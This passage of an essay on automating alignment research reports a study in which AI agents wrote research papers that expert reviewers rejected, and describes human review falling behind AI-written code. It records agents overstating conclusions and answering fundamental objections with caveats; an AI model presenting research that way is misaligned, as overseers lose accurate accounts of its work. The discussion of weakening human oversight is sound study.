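Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions for which no such score exists. These were the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional compute credits. The researchers who wrote those submissions then reviewed the results as they would review a conference submission.

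The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems themselves. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap".

This study is small. It covers two papers, and the reviewers had their own answers to the questions and knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers.

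The study also shows how much expertise evaluation can require. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Reviewing in this depth takes days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers. Reviewing a paper still took much less time than writing it, but only because the reviewers had already done the research. If AI systems work on questions that no person has studied, there won't be any reviewers with that experience.

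The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may be better at evaluating research than doing it. But they can't tell how accurate the tool is, because a tool that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

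The tool's criticism did not help the agents much. The tool listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They responded to fundamental objections by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too much on that verdict. Judging research therefore involves deciding which flaws matter as well as finding them.

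*Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates "conceptual alignment research" from other alignment research, and suggests that AI systems could first do a huge amount of the non-conceptual work to help people automate the conceptual work safely. The 2026 results fit this order, since agents did well when they had a score to improve and poorly when they had to decide what would answer the question. But progress on measurable problems helps with conceptual ones only if it gives people better ways to evaluate them.

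### When there is too much to review

Even if each piece of work is easy to evaluate, people may not have time to evaluate all of it. Suppose a report takes 100 hours to write and five hours to review, so one reviewer can keep up with 20 writers. If AI reduces the writing to one hour of human work, each writer needs five reviewers. Reviewing a report is as easy as it was before, but it is now most of the human work.

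*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something like this at a software company. In June 2025, the company set out to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026 it had roughly done so. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

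The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, but approved about twice as many without comment.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He et al. caution that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be easy to maintain. A software company can also often undo a bad change once it causes trouble, whereas developers who train a new AI system using flawed alignment research may not notice the flaw in time.

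Developers now use AI for much of the reviewing too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 percent of surveyed developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 89 percent checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. This is close to Leike's weak version of the claim, in which people evaluate with AI help. But between 13 and 23 percent also had AI write review comments autonomously.
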